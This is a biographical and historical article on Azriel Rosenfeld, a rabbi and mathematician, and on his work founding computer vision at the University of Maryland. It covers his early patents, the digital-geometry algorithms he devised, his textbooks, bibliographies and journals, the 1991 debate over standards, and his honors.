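# Azriel Rosenfeld (1931–2004): Orthodox Rabbi and Founder of Computer Vision at Maryland

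## From rabbinic ordination to the Maryland laboratory

Azriel Rosenfeld (1931–2004) was an American mathematician, an ordained Orthodox rabbi and one of the founders of computer vision, the field concerned with using computers to derive descriptions of scenes from camera images. He started the University of Maryland's computer vision laboratory in 1964 and worked at the university until he retired in 2001. He also wrote essays on Jewish law, including one in 1966 on whether an intelligent machine could be legally human.

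Rosenfeld trained as a rabbi and as a mathematician at nearly the same time. According to *Editorial*, Samet and Sanniti di Baja's (2005) introduction to a memorial issue of *Pattern Recognition Letters*, Yeshiva University in New York ordained him in 1952 and awarded him a doctorate in Hebrew letters in 1955. He earned a second doctorate, in mathematics, from Columbia University in 1957.

Orthodox ordination resembles admission to the bar more than the consecration of a priest. Rabbis examine the candidate on set parts of halakhah, Jewish religious law, and certify that he is fit to rule on them. Halakhah begins with the commandments in the Torah, the five books of Moses, and continues through the debates of the Talmud and the medieval codes. It covers food, the Sabbath, marriage, damages and homicide as well as worship. No legislature amends it, so when a new kind of case arises, someone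 asks a rabbi of standing, who writes a responsum giving his ruling and his reasons. Later authorities may cite, narrow or reject it, much as judges treat earlier cases. Rabbis have dealt with electric light and organ transplants in this way.

At Columbia, Rosenfeld worked under Ellis Kolchin, a leading figure in differential algebra, and he published a paper in that field in 1959. Differential algebra studies differential equations as school algebra studies polynomial equations, by using the rules their symbols obey, without first solving the equations. It adds a third operation, the derivative, to addition and multiplication, and defines it only by the rules for sums and products: (a + b)′ = a′ + b′ and (ab)′ = a′b + ab′.

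By the time that paper came out, he had been filing patents for more than a year.

### Industry: contour maps, radar and targets

Rosenfeld's first patent application, with co-inventors K. W. Gross and D. C. Gala, dates from December 1957, the year of his Columbia doctorate. The patent, *Automatic stereoplotter*, was issued in November 1959. A stereoplotter is a machine for drawing contour maps from pairs of aerial photographs that show the same ground from slightly different positions, much as a person's two eyes do. Two projectors overlap the photographs on a table, and an operator wearing colored filters sees a three-dimensional model of the terrain. Rosenfeld and colleagues (1959) proposed a machine that would need an operator only for setup.

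Their method sets the table at the height that represents one elevation. Wherever the ground has that elevation, both projectors throw the same piece of ground onto the same spot of the table, and everywhere else they throw two different pieces onto one spot. A television camera therefore scans each line of the table twice, once under each projector's lamp, and a circuit compares the brightness of the two readings spot by spot. Spots with unequal readings are ruled out, and the rest remain only possible matches, because two different pieces of ground can be equally bright.

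To filter out chance matches, the circuit stores a one or a zero for every spot and examines the spots in three-by-three groups. It prints a dot for the middle spot only if that spot and exactly two of its eight neighbors are ones. If fewer neighbors are ones, the match is probably a coincidence, since a contour line has to continue somewhere. If more are, the spot probably belongs to a plateau, which would print as a solid blot. Once the circuit has processed the whole table, the table rises to the next contour level and the scan starts again.

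The inventors worked through an example map of 700 spots by 400 lines at 30 levels, which gives 8.4 million spots to compare, and estimated it would take one hour. These figures are design assumptions rather than measurements. The inventors accepted that the map would have some gaps and stray dots.

The stereoplotter's grid of ones and zeros is close to what came to be the raw material of Rosenfeld's career, the digital image, or "digital picture" as he first called it. Rosenfeld (1998), in *From Image Analysis to Computer Vision*, his own history of the field, describes how to make one. Measure the lightness of a photograph at regularly spaced points, which is sampling. Then round each measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of levels, which is quantizing. The result is an array of numbers, and each number stands for one small cell of the image, a pixel. On a scale from 0 for black to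 7 for white, a dark path running slantwise over a pale field might give these rows:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

None of the numbers in the array is labeled "path". In the 1950s people could enter such numbers by punched card or tape, which was tedious, or use a scanner that turned the photograph into an electrical signal for the computer to sample.

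The other early patent, *Optical radar simulator* (Rosenfeld, 1960), gives the best evidence of where Rosenfeld was working. It describes a training device that he designed with Barry Berkowitz. They assigned the rights to the Ford Instrument Company, a division of Sperry Rand in Long Island City, New York. Inventors normally assign patent rights to their employer, so Rosenfeld very probably worked there when they filed in February 1958. The device imitates a radar screen by shining a thin fan of light over a model landscape. Radar picks up what the terrain sends straight back to the antenna, so the camera should sit at the lamp, but from there it cannot see the shadows that the lamp casts. Rosenfeld and Berkowitz put a second camera high above the model to find the shadows, and used its signal to blank out those areas in the first camera's picture.

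By 1962 he was at Budd Electronics, also in Long Island City, and by 1964 at the Budd Company's Information Sciences Center in McLean, Virginia. There he worked on photographic interpretation, which the government clearly needed. O'Connor (2022) quotes an October 1960 memo to the CIA's deputy director for intelligence. The memo proposed machines that could tell man-made features from natural ones and locate "specific shapes on photography as a means of target recognition".

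*An Approach to Automatic Photographic Interpretation* (Rosenfeld, 1962), a talk he gave to a military electronics convention, shows why aerial photographs in particular led to image analysis, the derivation of a description from an image. Rosenfeld pointed out that a good aerial photograph contains billions of bits of information, and that a human interpreter plainly does not work through them all before recognizing an airfield. Most of that information is redundant for the purpose. A machine would first have to reduce the photograph to a description with just enough detail to recognize the target. He proposed basing this description on shape and size, which reveal storage tanks, ships and aircraft, and on texture, the local pattern of light and dark. A city is full of small contrasts, for example, while open water has almost none.

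Texture posed another difficulty. If the machine cuts the photograph into fixed squares and measures each one, a square that straddles a town and a field will match neither and may look like a third kind of terrain that isn't there. If it instead measures a small window at every position, it produces more numbers than the photograph originally contained. Rosenfeld wanted the machine to find the natural regions first and then measure them. He had tried a simple version along a single line, but admitted that extending it to two dimensions would probably take more than repeating it in every direction.

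Rosenfeld could also borrow little from the machines being developed to read print. As Rosenfeld (1965) observed in *Automatic Imagery Interpretation*, letters are black on white paper, whereas a vehicle in a landscape has no standard brightness to set it apart. He also noted that a person may recognize part of a scene more easily than a whole image of one thing, because the part comes with its surroundings, while for a machine the whole image is easier to identify. A machine might even report correctly that an image contains a certain object without being able to locate it, which is difficult to imagine in a human interpreter. He expected that machines would not soon replace interpreters except in the simplest tasks, but that they could sort photographs by priority, flag possible finds for a person to check, and take measurements.

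Budd's work on clouds tested some of this. Between July 1963 and September 1964, Rosenfeld led a study for NASA of pictures from TIROS, the first series of weather satellites, with the psychologist Charles Fried and the data-processing analyst James Orton. The Budd Company's *Study of Cloud Patterns as Seen by Meteorological Satellites* (1964) examined how large a piece of a picture a machine should use to identify a type of cloud. The team drew about fifty maps of cloud cover and wrote programs to measure the regions on them. The size of a region set the upper limit, since a larger piece would mix cloud types. For the lower limit, they tested how small a piece human observers could still identify.

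The lower limit is the weaker of the two because it assumes that a machine will fail where people fail. In the same report, the team concedes that recognition by people is neither necessary nor sufficient for recognition by machine. They also chose pictures with no ground showing, so they did not have to tell cloud from snow or land. They concluded that automatic classification was plausible, which is about as much as the evidence supported. The society for photogrammetry (measurement from photographs) listed *Automatic Cloud Interpretation*, a paper by the same three men, on the contents page of its journal for November 1965 (ASPRS (1965)).

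Rosenfeld remained active in Orthodox Jewish life during these years. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported his election as president of the Association of Orthodox Jewish Scientists, and described him as director of research at Budd Electronics and assistant professor of physics at Yeshiva University. The report is undated, but the Budd post places it between the Ford Instrument filing of 1958 and his move to Maryland in 1964, most likely in the early 1960s. The association began at the end of 1947, when the physicist Elmer Offenbacher gathered ten graduate students and two PhDs in his Manhattan home. By 1951 its board was already considering what part scientists should play in halakhic questions about science, and two of its members discussed the subject that year with the head of the Lubavitch Hasidic movement.

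### Maryland

Rosenfeld joined the University of Maryland's Computer Science Center in 1964. The university dates its Computer Vision Laboratory to the same year, and Rosenfeld evidently counted from then too, since he published a twenty-year retrospective of computer vision research at the university in 1984. "Image analysis" would be a more exact name for the early work. In his 1998 history, Rosenfeld reserved "computer vision" for later work, which began when artificial intelligence researchers took up robots and needed to recover three-dimensional scenes, at first from single images and eventually from sequences recorded by a moving camera.

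That change led him to found a second institution, the Center for Automation Research, which he directed until 2001. According to Samet and Sanniti di Baja, he set it up because he strongly believed that computer vision and robotics should be integrated. Someone looking for an airfield in a photograph can treat the image as a flat pattern, but guiding a robot arm to a part requires knowing how far away the part is and which way it is turned. Rosenfeld had encountered depth before, in the stereoplotter. *Azriel Rosenfeld*, an IEEE Computer Society award profile, records that he became a certified manufacturing engineer in 1988 and held affiliate professorships in computer science, psychology and engineering.

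He supervised nearly 60 doctoral theses. His student Larry Davis became a professor at Maryland, where he worked on tracking people in video, and Narendra Ahuja went to the University of Illinois. Matti Pietikäinen built up a vision group at the University of Oulu in Finland and helped to develop local binary patterns, a measure of texture that labels each pixel according to which of its neighbors are at least as light as it is. Davis, Ahuja and another former student, Angela Wu, appear in a group photograph of fourteen speakers, with Rosenfeld among them, from the University of Auckland's *Workshop on Computer Vision and Image Analysis To Commemorate Azriel Rosenfeld's Career*.

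Much of the money that can be traced came from the armed forces. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported work on the ideas in the 1965 paper on imagery, and the Office of Naval Research paid for the 1998 history. NASA, a civilian agency, paid for the cloud study. These acknowledgments cover only particular pieces of work, so the laboratory's whole budget is unknown, but the military funding fits the airfields and military vehicles Rosenfeld used as examples in his early papers.

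Rosenfeld also advised the federal government. In 1985 he chaired a panel that briefed the President's science advisor on computer vision. The National Research Council, which organizes expert advice for the federal government, had appointed the panel, and he sat on the council's Vision Committee from 1985 to 1988. According to the IEEE Computer Society, he also served in 1982–3 and 1986–8 on a task force that reviewed automatic target recognition for the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon. Target recognition had been the subject of his talk in 1962. In 1998 he wrote that people had examined only a small fraction of the world's satellite images in any detail.

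Yeshiva University, where he had studied, gave him an honorary doctorate in 2000. He retired the next year and died in February 2004, at 73.

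## How he made pictures computable

A computer can analyze a digital image or process it into another image, for example by sharpening it. In his 1998 history, Rosenfeld explained why image processing had an easier start than image analysis. Engineers already had a well-developed theory of signals, such as the varying voltage on a telephone line. An image can be treated as a signal that varies across two dimensions, so they could apply most of that theory to compress images, correct blur and reduce noise.

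Image analysis had almost no existing theory to draw on. Fourier analysis, a standard tool for signals, breaks them into regular waves, but the things people look for in images are seldom wave-shaped. Another standard tool, searching for exact copies of a known pattern, is little help with blood cells because no two look the same. Research groups therefore built separate systems for printed letters, cells, particle tracks and aerial photographs, and general theories were slow to emerge.

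Rosenfeld saw the same few steps in nearly all of these systems. The program first divides the image into parts, a step called segmentation. It measures properties of each part, such as its area or texture, and relations between parts, such as "darker than" or "surrounded by". It then uses these properties and relations to classify the parts or describe the whole image. The description can be a graph, with a node for each part and a labeled line for each relation. Some researchers wrote grammars for images, by analogy with parsing a sentence into clauses and phrases.

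Segmentation is easiest when the parts differ in lightness. In the array of the dark path, nine pixels have the value 6 and three have the value 1, so a threshold of 3 separates path from field. In a real photograph, a histogram of the values has two humps, and the threshold goes in the valley between them. This works for print on paper and for stained cells, whose nuclei are darker than the rest. Thresholding fails under uneven light, because a shaded piece of field can be darker than a sunlit piece of path. A program can then look for edges, where the lightness jumps between neighboring pixels, but it still has to link the jumps into a boundary.

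The three pixels that the threshold picks out in the small array touch only at their corners, so a program still needs a rule for whether they make one path or three specks. Any count or measurement of the parts depends on that rule.

### Pixels that touch at a corner

Two pixels are 4-adjacent if they share a side, and 8-adjacent if they share a side or a corner. The names come from the number of neighbors a pixel has under each definition. A set of pixels is connected if a chain of adjacent pixels within the set joins any two of its members. The path is therefore connected under 8-adjacency but falls into three pieces under 4-adjacency.

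Rosenfeld and his Maryland colleague John Pfaltz showed in *Sequential Operations in Digital Picture Processing* (1966) that using 8-adjacency for everything causes trouble with closed curves. The smallest closed curve under 8-adjacency is a ring of four pixels, N, E, S and W, around a center pixel C. The pixels marked "o" lie outside it.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | o | o | o | o |
| o | o | N | o | o |
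| o | W | C | E | o |
| o | o | S | o | o |
| o | o | o | o | o |

In ordinary geometry, a curve must be closed to separate an inside from an outside. On a pixel grid, this rule can fail when four object pixels form a ring around a background pixel C, one on each side. If diagonal contact counts as a connection for both object and background, the ring is connected, but C is also connected to the four outside pixels at its corners. If diagonal contact counts for neither, the ring is four separate pixels that still enclose C. Rosenfeld and Pfaltz found this "unsatisfying intuitively" but accepted that it was not a mathematical contradiction. It is still a practical difficulty for a program that has to find the holes in a shape.

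The problem arises wherever four pixels meet at a point, as N, E, C and the outside pixel to the upper right of C do. N and E are diagonal neighbors there, and so are C and the outside pixel. If both diagonals count as contact, the ring is connected at that point, but C is still connected to the outside. If neither counts, the ring is broken there, but C is still separated from the outside pixel. The rule therefore has to count exactly one of the two diagonals as contact.

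Using 8-adjacency for the object and 4-adjacency for the background does this. N, E, S and W then form a single ring. The only pixels that share a side with C are those four, so C is shut in, while the outside pixels still connect with one another around the ring. The opposite assignment is also consistent, although it gives a different account of the same image:

| Object | Background | The four pixels | The center |
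|---|---|---|---|
| 8-adjacency | 8-adjacency | one ring | open to the outside |
| 4-adjacency | 4-adjacency | four pieces | enclosed |
| 8-adjacency | 4-adjacency | one ring | enclosed |
| 4-adjacency | 8-adjacency | four pieces | open to the outside |

Rosenfeld and Pfaltz stated the problem in their 1966 paper but did not give the mixed rule. The only cure they offered was to use hexagonal cells, which share a side with every cell they touch. Camera designers settled on square pixels, so this remained mostly a theoretical option. According to *Algorithms for Picture Analysis* (2005), a set of University of Auckland lecture notes, Richard Duda, Peter Hart and J. H. Munson proposed the mixed rule in 1967, and Rosenfeld proved in 1974 that it works. His own *Connectivity in Digital Pictures* (1970) cites a March 1967 research report by Duda and colleagues.

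He proved that the regions of a two-valued image always form a tree under the mixed rule. Lines drawn between every two regions that touch never make a loop, and every region except the outer background lies directly inside exactly one other region. For the ring, the tree is a chain from the outside to the ring to the center. For a printed B, it runs from the paper to the letter and then branches to the two holes, so a program can count the holes by counting branches.

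The rule works only for images with two values, because an image with many gray levels has no single background. The remedy in the Auckland notes follows the same principle by counting only one of the two diagonals at each point where four pixels meet.

### Labels and distances

Most of the 1966 paper is about the order in which a computer should process the pixels. A local operation gives a pixel a new value based on its old value and those of its immediate neighbors. Researchers generally applied such operations "in parallel", which meant that every pixel's new value depended only on old values, as if the machine were processing all the pixels at once. Rosenfeld and Pfaltz proposed going through the pixels one at a time and using each new value as soon as it was available. They proved that either approach can do whatever the other can, but theirs was faster on the computers available at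 the time.

Their first example was labeling, which gives every pixel in a connected part the same label and each part a different label. The program scans the image row by row. When it reaches an object pixel, it checks the four neighbors it has already visited, one to the left and three in the row above. If none of them belongs to the object, the pixel gets a new label. If they carry one label, the pixel takes that label. If they carry two, parts that looked separate are joined, so the program uses the smaller label and records in a table that the two are equivalent. The two arms of a U, for example, start with different labels and meet at the bottom. A final scan replaces the duplicate labels.

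Once the parts are labeled, the program can count them and measure each one's area by counting the pixels with its label. The paper cited blood cell counting as one existing use of blob counting. The section *Extraction and Analysis of Connected Components and Boundaries* in VisionBib, an online bibliography of computer vision, lists the 1966 paper as the original source of the standard algorithm.

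The second example was the distance transform, which replaces each object pixel with its distance from the nearest background pixel. Rosenfeld and Pfaltz measured this in horizontal and vertical steps, or city-block distance, since it is how far one walks on a grid of streets. Their method needs two passes. Consider a square of 5 by 5 object pixels with background, value 0, on every side. The first pass runs from the top left to the bottom right. At each object pixel, the program takes the smaller of the values above and to the left, and adds one:

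| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

These numbers take account only of background above and to the left, so the bottom right corner has a 5 although it lies next to the background. The second pass runs backward from that corner. Each pixel keeps its value unless the value below or to the right, plus one, is smaller. The corner drops to 1, its neighbors follow, and the result is a set of rings with the values 1, 2 and 3:

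| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For an image of m rows and n columns, the sequential method takes 2mn local operations. The parallel method repeats its operation over the whole image m + n times, which takes mn(m + n) operations on an ordinary computer. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that is two billion operations instead of two million. Rosenfeld and Pfaltz acknowledged that the parallel method would be faster on a truly parallel machine, which could do the same job in 2,000 steps.

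The transform also yields what Rosenfeld and Pfaltz called a skeleton, made up of its local maxima. A pixel is a local maximum if no pixel that shares a side with it has a higher value. In the first row of the square, the middle three pixels are excluded because each has a 2 below it, while the two corners stay. In the second row, the middle 2 is excluded because it has the 3 below it, but the 2s on either side of it stay because they have no higher neighbor. Applying the same test to the remaining pixels leaves the nine on the two diagonals. A reverse procedure can rebuild all 25 values from these nine. It subtracts one from a skeleton pixel's value for every step away from it, and gives each pixel the highest value it can get this way. Rosenfeld and Pfaltz proved that no smaller selection of the values would suffice.

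The idea of a skeleton came from Harry Blum, who imagined a wave spreading inward from the edge of a shape and suggested that the places where it meets itself might matter in human perception. Rosenfeld and Pfaltz did not claim this for their skeleton. Theirs used city-block distance, in which a point three steps across and four steps down is seven steps away, though it is only five in a straight line. As a result, the skeleton changes when the shape is rotated. In their printout, a circle did not shrink to its center as a true circle should.

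They used the skeleton to find elongated parts of a shape. This takes more than comparing length with width, because a coiled snake is still elongated. The skeleton of a narrow part is a long run of low values. They invented a map with a lake, a bay, a river and some creeks, kept the skeleton pixels with values of 5 or less, and discarded all but the large clusters. When they rebuilt the shape from the remaining pixels, they got back the river, the creeks and a narrow loop of lake around an island, but not the main body of the lake. The map was only an illustration, and they called the cutoff arbitrary, but a hydrographer could use the result. It addressed the kind of problem Rosenfeld had worked on at Budd, where he and his colleagues had written early versions of both programs.

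Later researchers improved the measure of distance but kept the basic idea. Borgefors (1986) dated the first sequential distance transforms to 1966. She described them as approximating distances across a whole image by passing on distances between neighboring pixels. One of her applications divided an image into zones according to which marked pixel was nearest.

Other familiar geometric notions were also hard to carry over to a grid. A digitized straight line is usually a staircase, so a program needs a way to tell which staircases could have come from a straight line. Rosenfeld and Kim reviewed that question in *Digital Straightness and Convexity* (1980), along with the corresponding one for convex shapes, which have no dents. Decades later, Chen and Coeurjolly reported in *Digital Geometry, a Survey* (2018) that digital geometry had contributed considerably to image segmentation and the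 analysis of large data sets.

### Two textbooks

A newcomer in the 1960s would have had trouble finding this material because papers were spread over general engineering and computing conferences and meetings on particular kinds of image. Someone who worked on cells could easily miss a method devised for aerial photographs. Some important work never reached a journal. Rosenfeld regretted that one early discussion of edge detection had appeared only as a report, and he also had to cite a report for Duda's work.

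Rosenfeld's *Picture Processing by Computer* (1969) collected the common methods in 196 pages. In his 1998 history, he counts it as the first book on image processing and analysis, and refers readers to its chapters on properties computed as weighted sums of pixel values and on segmentation and the detection of local features. The book had been translated into Japanese and Russian by 1972. In their *Editorial* for a memorial issue, Samet and Sanniti di Baja credited it with putting the field on "a sound theoretical footing". Praise is expected in a memorial issue, but the book did let students learn the subject without first choosing whether to work on images of letters, cells or airfields.

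Seven years later, Rosenfeld and Kak's 457-page *Digital Picture Processing* (1976) replaced it. Avinash Kak also wrote on tomography, the reconstruction of cross sections from X-ray measurements. The book, which its publisher described in 1976 as "technique-oriented", began with the mathematics and human visual perception, then covered digitization, compression and enhancement. Much of this was image processing in the strict sense, so the book combined the inherited theory with the newer one. The second edition of 1982 filled two volumes, and the publisher explained in a note that five years of rapid growth had forced extensive revisions and new topics. According to Purdue University's *Books Authored by Avi Kak*, the Science Citation Index declared the book a citation classic in 1988.

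### Why vision stayed hard

By 1998, Rosenfeld was not especially pleased with what some forty years of research had achieved. He wrote that it had produced many elegant models and algorithms, but that practical progress had come largely from enormous increases in computing power, which allowed even "brute force" methods to run quickly.

Rosenfeld gave several reasons why vision remained hard. Many of its tasks, such as recognizing a building, have no exact mathematical definition. Others have too many solutions, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. But he thought the main reason was that the scene models in use were unrealistic. A scene model is the set of assumptions, often unstated, that a program relies on about the world. For example, a program that infers the slope of a surface from its shading may assume simple lighting and a surface that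 reflects evenly, but few real scenes meet those conditions. He expected the problem to persist "for a long time to come".

He nevertheless thought that computers might come to see adequately without good models. Animals do well in the real world, possibly because they take in redundant visual information and process it in several ways, so that errors show up as inconsistencies. Computer systems had been designed without such redundancy to reduce computation. Faster processors made it practical, and he predicted gradual improvement as complex algorithms came into use outside the laboratory.

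Neural networks have since taken over. These are programs with very many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on large collections of images. They support much of his diagnosis, since no one has to write down what a street looks like, and the training depends on amounts of computing that no one had in 1998. But he did not foresee the method. His closing remarks do not mention learning from examples, and earlier in the paper he set statistical classification aside because it was not specific to images. In his general scheme, a person decides which properties to measure, and the more important change turned out to be that neural networks learn these properties in training.

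## Journals, bibliographies and societies: in what sense he was a founder

People who call Rosenfeld a founder of computer vision may mean that he did the research before anyone else, that he devised methods others still use, or that he built the journals, meetings and reference works a new field needs. His claim to being first is the weakest of the three, and the best evidence of that is his own history of the field.

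### Who came first

In that 1998 history, Rosenfeld credited Lawrence Roberts of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with the first doctoral dissertation on three-dimensional scenes. Roberts worked in the early 1960s with pictures of flat-sided blocks. His program looked for edges by subtracting diagonally neighboring pixels from each other. It fitted straight lines to the edges, then searched a small library of solids, such as a cube and a wedge, for one that would produce those lines in perspective from some viewpoint. It could combine several solids to represent a more complicated object.

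Most of the other early dissertations that Rosenfeld singled out also came from MIT. Adolfo Guzman wrote the first on using outlines to work out which regions of an image belong to the same solid. For example, where one line ends against another to form a T, the surface beyond the bar of the T probably lies in front. Berthold Horn followed in 1970 with the first on inferring the slope of a surface from its shading, and Shimon Ullman in 1977 with the first on analyzing motion by matching points from one image to the next.

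Rosenfeld did not claim priority for flat images either. He wrote that in the 1950s others had begun to automate the examination of cells and the search for roads and buildings in aerial photographs, and that a paper from that decade had already pointed out that the rate of change of lightness reveals edges. His account carries weight because he had been cataloging the literature for almost thirty years when he wrote it, and because scientists seldom give away priority that belongs to them.

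Linda Shapiro's history of the field's first fifty years, *Computer Vision*, also begins with Roberts. She writes that Rosenfeld is "sometimes called the Father of Computer Vision" but doesn't say by whom. She credits Roberts with covering every stage of recognizing a solid object, from capturing the image to matching it with a model, and Rosenfeld with the Maryland group, the first textbook and the first journal. She dates the group to about 1963, a year earlier than the university does. Shapiro was also a colleague of Rosenfeld's. She worked with him at Maryland for a week in about 1977 and edited a book with him in 1992.

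She also reports an opinion that MIT's focus on line drawings kept the field away from realistic images. If so, Rosenfeld's work, which included satellite pictures of clouds, was more than preparation for the study of blocks.

A third candidate for the field's beginning is a 1966 project at MIT. According to *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a university mailing list, the project gave undergraduates a summer to make a computer recognize the objects in an image, and some people see it as the field's "ceremonial" birth. Rosenfeld mentioned a mid-1960s attempt at MIT to recognize hand tools, possibly the same project, and recorded that it failed.

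Rosenfeld used "computer vision" to mean recovering three-dimensional scenes from an unknown viewpoint, and in that sense Roberts has the best claim to have started it. It is hard to name a single founder if the term also includes work on flat images, because several groups were doing that in the 1950s.

Rosenfeld has a stronger claim to have devised the field's methods, though he shares it. He and Pfaltz devised the labeling algorithm and the distance transform, but the skeleton began with Blum and the mixed adjacency rule with Duda's group. Shapiro ranks his work with Larry Davis on relaxation among the most important chapters of a 1978 collection. In relaxation, a program gives each part of an image several possible labels, each with a score, and repeatedly adjusts the scores to fit those of neighboring parts. For instance, a blue region might be sky or lake. If the region in the middle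 of it is probably a boat, the score for "lake" rises and the score for "sky" falls, which in turn affects the scores of the regions along the shore. Such methods are components for other people's systems, whereas Roberts had built a complete system.

### The journal and the bibliographies

When Rosenfeld published his first textbook in 1969, pattern recognition had had a journal for one year, and image processing had none. *Computer Graphics and Image Processing* followed in 1972. The IEEE Computer Society describes Rosenfeld as its founding editor, and Shapiro writes that he initiated it. The editors of the 2005 memorial issue, who knew him well, wrote that he co-founded it. These accounts can all be true, since a founding editor may have co-founders, but the last is the safest.

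The IEEE Computer Society also calls it the first journal in computer image analysis. That claim holds only if the pattern recognition journal of 1968 is left out. Rosenfeld more narrowly called it the first journal on computer graphics and image processing, and noted that it included image analysis.

The founders put the two subjects together because they thought them closely related. Graphics turns a description into an image, and image analysis does the reverse. In 1983 the journal became *Computer Vision, Graphics, and Image Processing*, and in 1991 it split into one journal for image understanding and another for graphical models and image processing. The first has been *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* since 1995. The memorial editors thought the founders had been right, because graphics conferences were by then full of image processing papers. But the journal had split, and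 Rosenfeld himself had begun to separate the subjects in his bibliography for 1990, where he announced that future editions would not cover image synthesis in detail.

The bibliographies probably did more than the journal to gather the field's scattered literature. Rosenfeld published the first in 1969 and the second, for 1969–71, in 1973. In his 1998 history he wrote that they had appeared annually since then, but the first annual list, for 1972, came out in the new journal's opening volume, dated 1972. The first ten lists run through 1979 and contain nearly 5,000 references. The list for 1990 alone has about 1,600.

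He arranged that list under ten headings. Most were for techniques or problems, such as texture, stereo, motion and shape, and only one was for applications, so readers could find methods from outside their own specialty. Rosenfeld did not summarize the papers or help readers judge their quality. He covered almost only a chosen set of American and international journals and proceedings, so readers could easily miss work published elsewhere.

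Keith Price, who compiles the online bibliography VisionBib, calls Rosenfeld's series "the standard printed bibliography for computer vision" in its *3.6.1.1 Bibliographical Information*. There is also some evidence that people used the series. By 1994 Mike Clarkson of York University in Ontario had converted the lists into a standard format for computers. The result, which an online collection listed as Rosenfeld's *Image Analysis and Computer Vision Bibliography*, held 7,617 references up to 1990. The University of Surrey's *External Sites With Relevant Bibliographies* listed commands that members of a research group there could use to search the lists by author or topic. Price still keeps the lists for 1984–1998 online beside his own bibliography, which covered more than 255,000 papers by 2024, according to VisionBib.

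Rosenfeld made thirty of these lists. The last covered 1999 and appeared in May 2000, although the memorial editors wrote that he kept up the work every year until he retired in 2001. They may have had another bibliography in mind. In 2001 Rosenfeld published an annotated guide to the field's early literature, from 1955 to 1979.

### Conferences and an international society

In the late 1960s Rosenfeld began helping to edit the papers of specialist meetings, starting with a 1967 symposium in Washington on the automatic interpretation of photographs. A regular international conference series on pattern recognition began in Washington in 1973. King-Sun Fu of Purdue University chaired the first conference, and Rosenfeld chaired the third, in Coronado, California, in November 1976. By Rosenfeld's account, most of the papers in the series dealt with images.

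The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) grew out of these conferences. Their standing committee wanted a permanent professional body, and its members drafted a constitution between October 1974 and May 1976. IAPR's *ICPR History* dates the formal founding to the Coronado conference, where the committee approved the constitution and the association got its first officers. IAPR's *50th Anniversary* dates the formal start to January 1, 1978, after the bylaws were drafted, and the memorial editors also used 1978. The governing board first met in November 1978 at the Kyoto conference, which was the first the association sponsored.

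Fu has a stronger claim than Rosenfeld to be the association's founder. According to IAPR's *Portrait of King-Sun Fu*, he was a leading organizer, worked on the constitution until its ratification and served as the first president, from 1976 to 1978. He was also the first editor of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, started in 1979, which the IAPR calls the most influential journal in pattern recognition. Rosenfeld sat on the association's governing board from 1978 to 1985 and was its president from 1980 to 1982.

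The IEEE Computer Society credits Rosenfeld with co-chairing the field's "first international conference" in 1987. This must be the first International Conference on Computer Vision, since the pattern recognition series was fourteen years old by then. As with the journal, whether it was the first depends on how the field is defined. Rosenfeld shared nearly all of this organizing with others, except for the bibliographies, which he compiled under his own name for three decades. His claim as a builder of institutions rests on how much of the shared work he took part in.

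### The 1991 dispute over standards

In January 1991, as the journal was splitting, the half devoted to image understanding published "Ignorance, Myopia, and Naivete in Computer Vision Systems", an attack on the field by Ramesh Jain and Thomas Binford, who had started Stanford's computer vision group. VisionBib's *3.6.2 Dialogs, Discussions and Debates* summarizes the article's subject as the failure to develop vision systems that work in general cases.

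In a later blog post, *Research in Computer Vision (and many other fields)*, Jain repeated the article's mock recipe for research. A researcher sets out to solve problem X, finds it too complex, and keeps simplifying it until it is solvable. The next step is to "call the press and claim that you have solved X", then move on to Y. Jain recalled that the article caused considerable controversy, and thought that with a few changes it would still apply, in other fields as well. In his view, academics easily come to treat publications as the purpose of research rather than as reports on it.

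Rosenfeld and his Maryland colleague Yiannis Aloimonos published a five-page reply in the same issue. UT Austin's *Theory and Practice* quotes them on what looks like the same question, without naming its source. They warned against assuming that practical results come from successful theories, because successful theories had grown out of engineering observations at least as often. If the passage comes from the reply, they agreed with their critics that the field should learn from working systems, and were not defending theory for its own sake. The quotation doesn't show how they answered the charge of solving easy substitutes for hard problems.

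Thomas Huang's contribution was titled "Computer Vision Needs More Experiments and Applications". Three more commentaries appeared that year, two in the January issue. According to VisionBib, Rosenfeld listed the attack and the responses in his bibliography for 1991. He had used the journal for open argument before. In 1986 he published a position paper there on "expert" vision systems, along with comments from seven other researchers.

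Later assessments give Jain and Binford considerable support. Rosenfeld's 1998 complaint about unrealistic scene models is close to theirs, since such models often result from simplifying the problem. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) likewise concluded that early vision research had no adequate empirical method or tradition to guide testing and replication. But it also points to slow computers and a shortage of images. Those limits forced researchers to simplify, regardless of what they then told the press.

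### Honors

Rosenfeld's main awards recognized his body of work more than any one discovery. In 1985 the engineering society IEEE gave him its Emanuel Piore Award, for achievement in information processing. In 1988 he was the first recipient of the K.S. Fu Prize, the IAPR's highest honor, named after his fellow organizer. In 1994 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Harry H. Goode Memorial Award for "fundamental contributions to the fields of pattern recognition ...". In 1995 he received the IEEE's Norbert Wiener Award, which honors work on systems and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

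At the 2007 International Conference on Computer Vision in Rio de Janeiro, the IEEE Computer Society's technical committee on pattern analysis and machine intelligence (TCPAMI) set up another award, this one in Rosenfeld's name. According to TCPAMI's *PAMI Azriel Rosenfeld Lifetime Achievement Award*, it honors significant contributions to computer vision over a long career, and nominators must describe a candidate's contributions to education, administration, commercialization and service as well as research. These criteria suit an award named after Rosenfeld, who spent so much of his time on journals and bibliographies.

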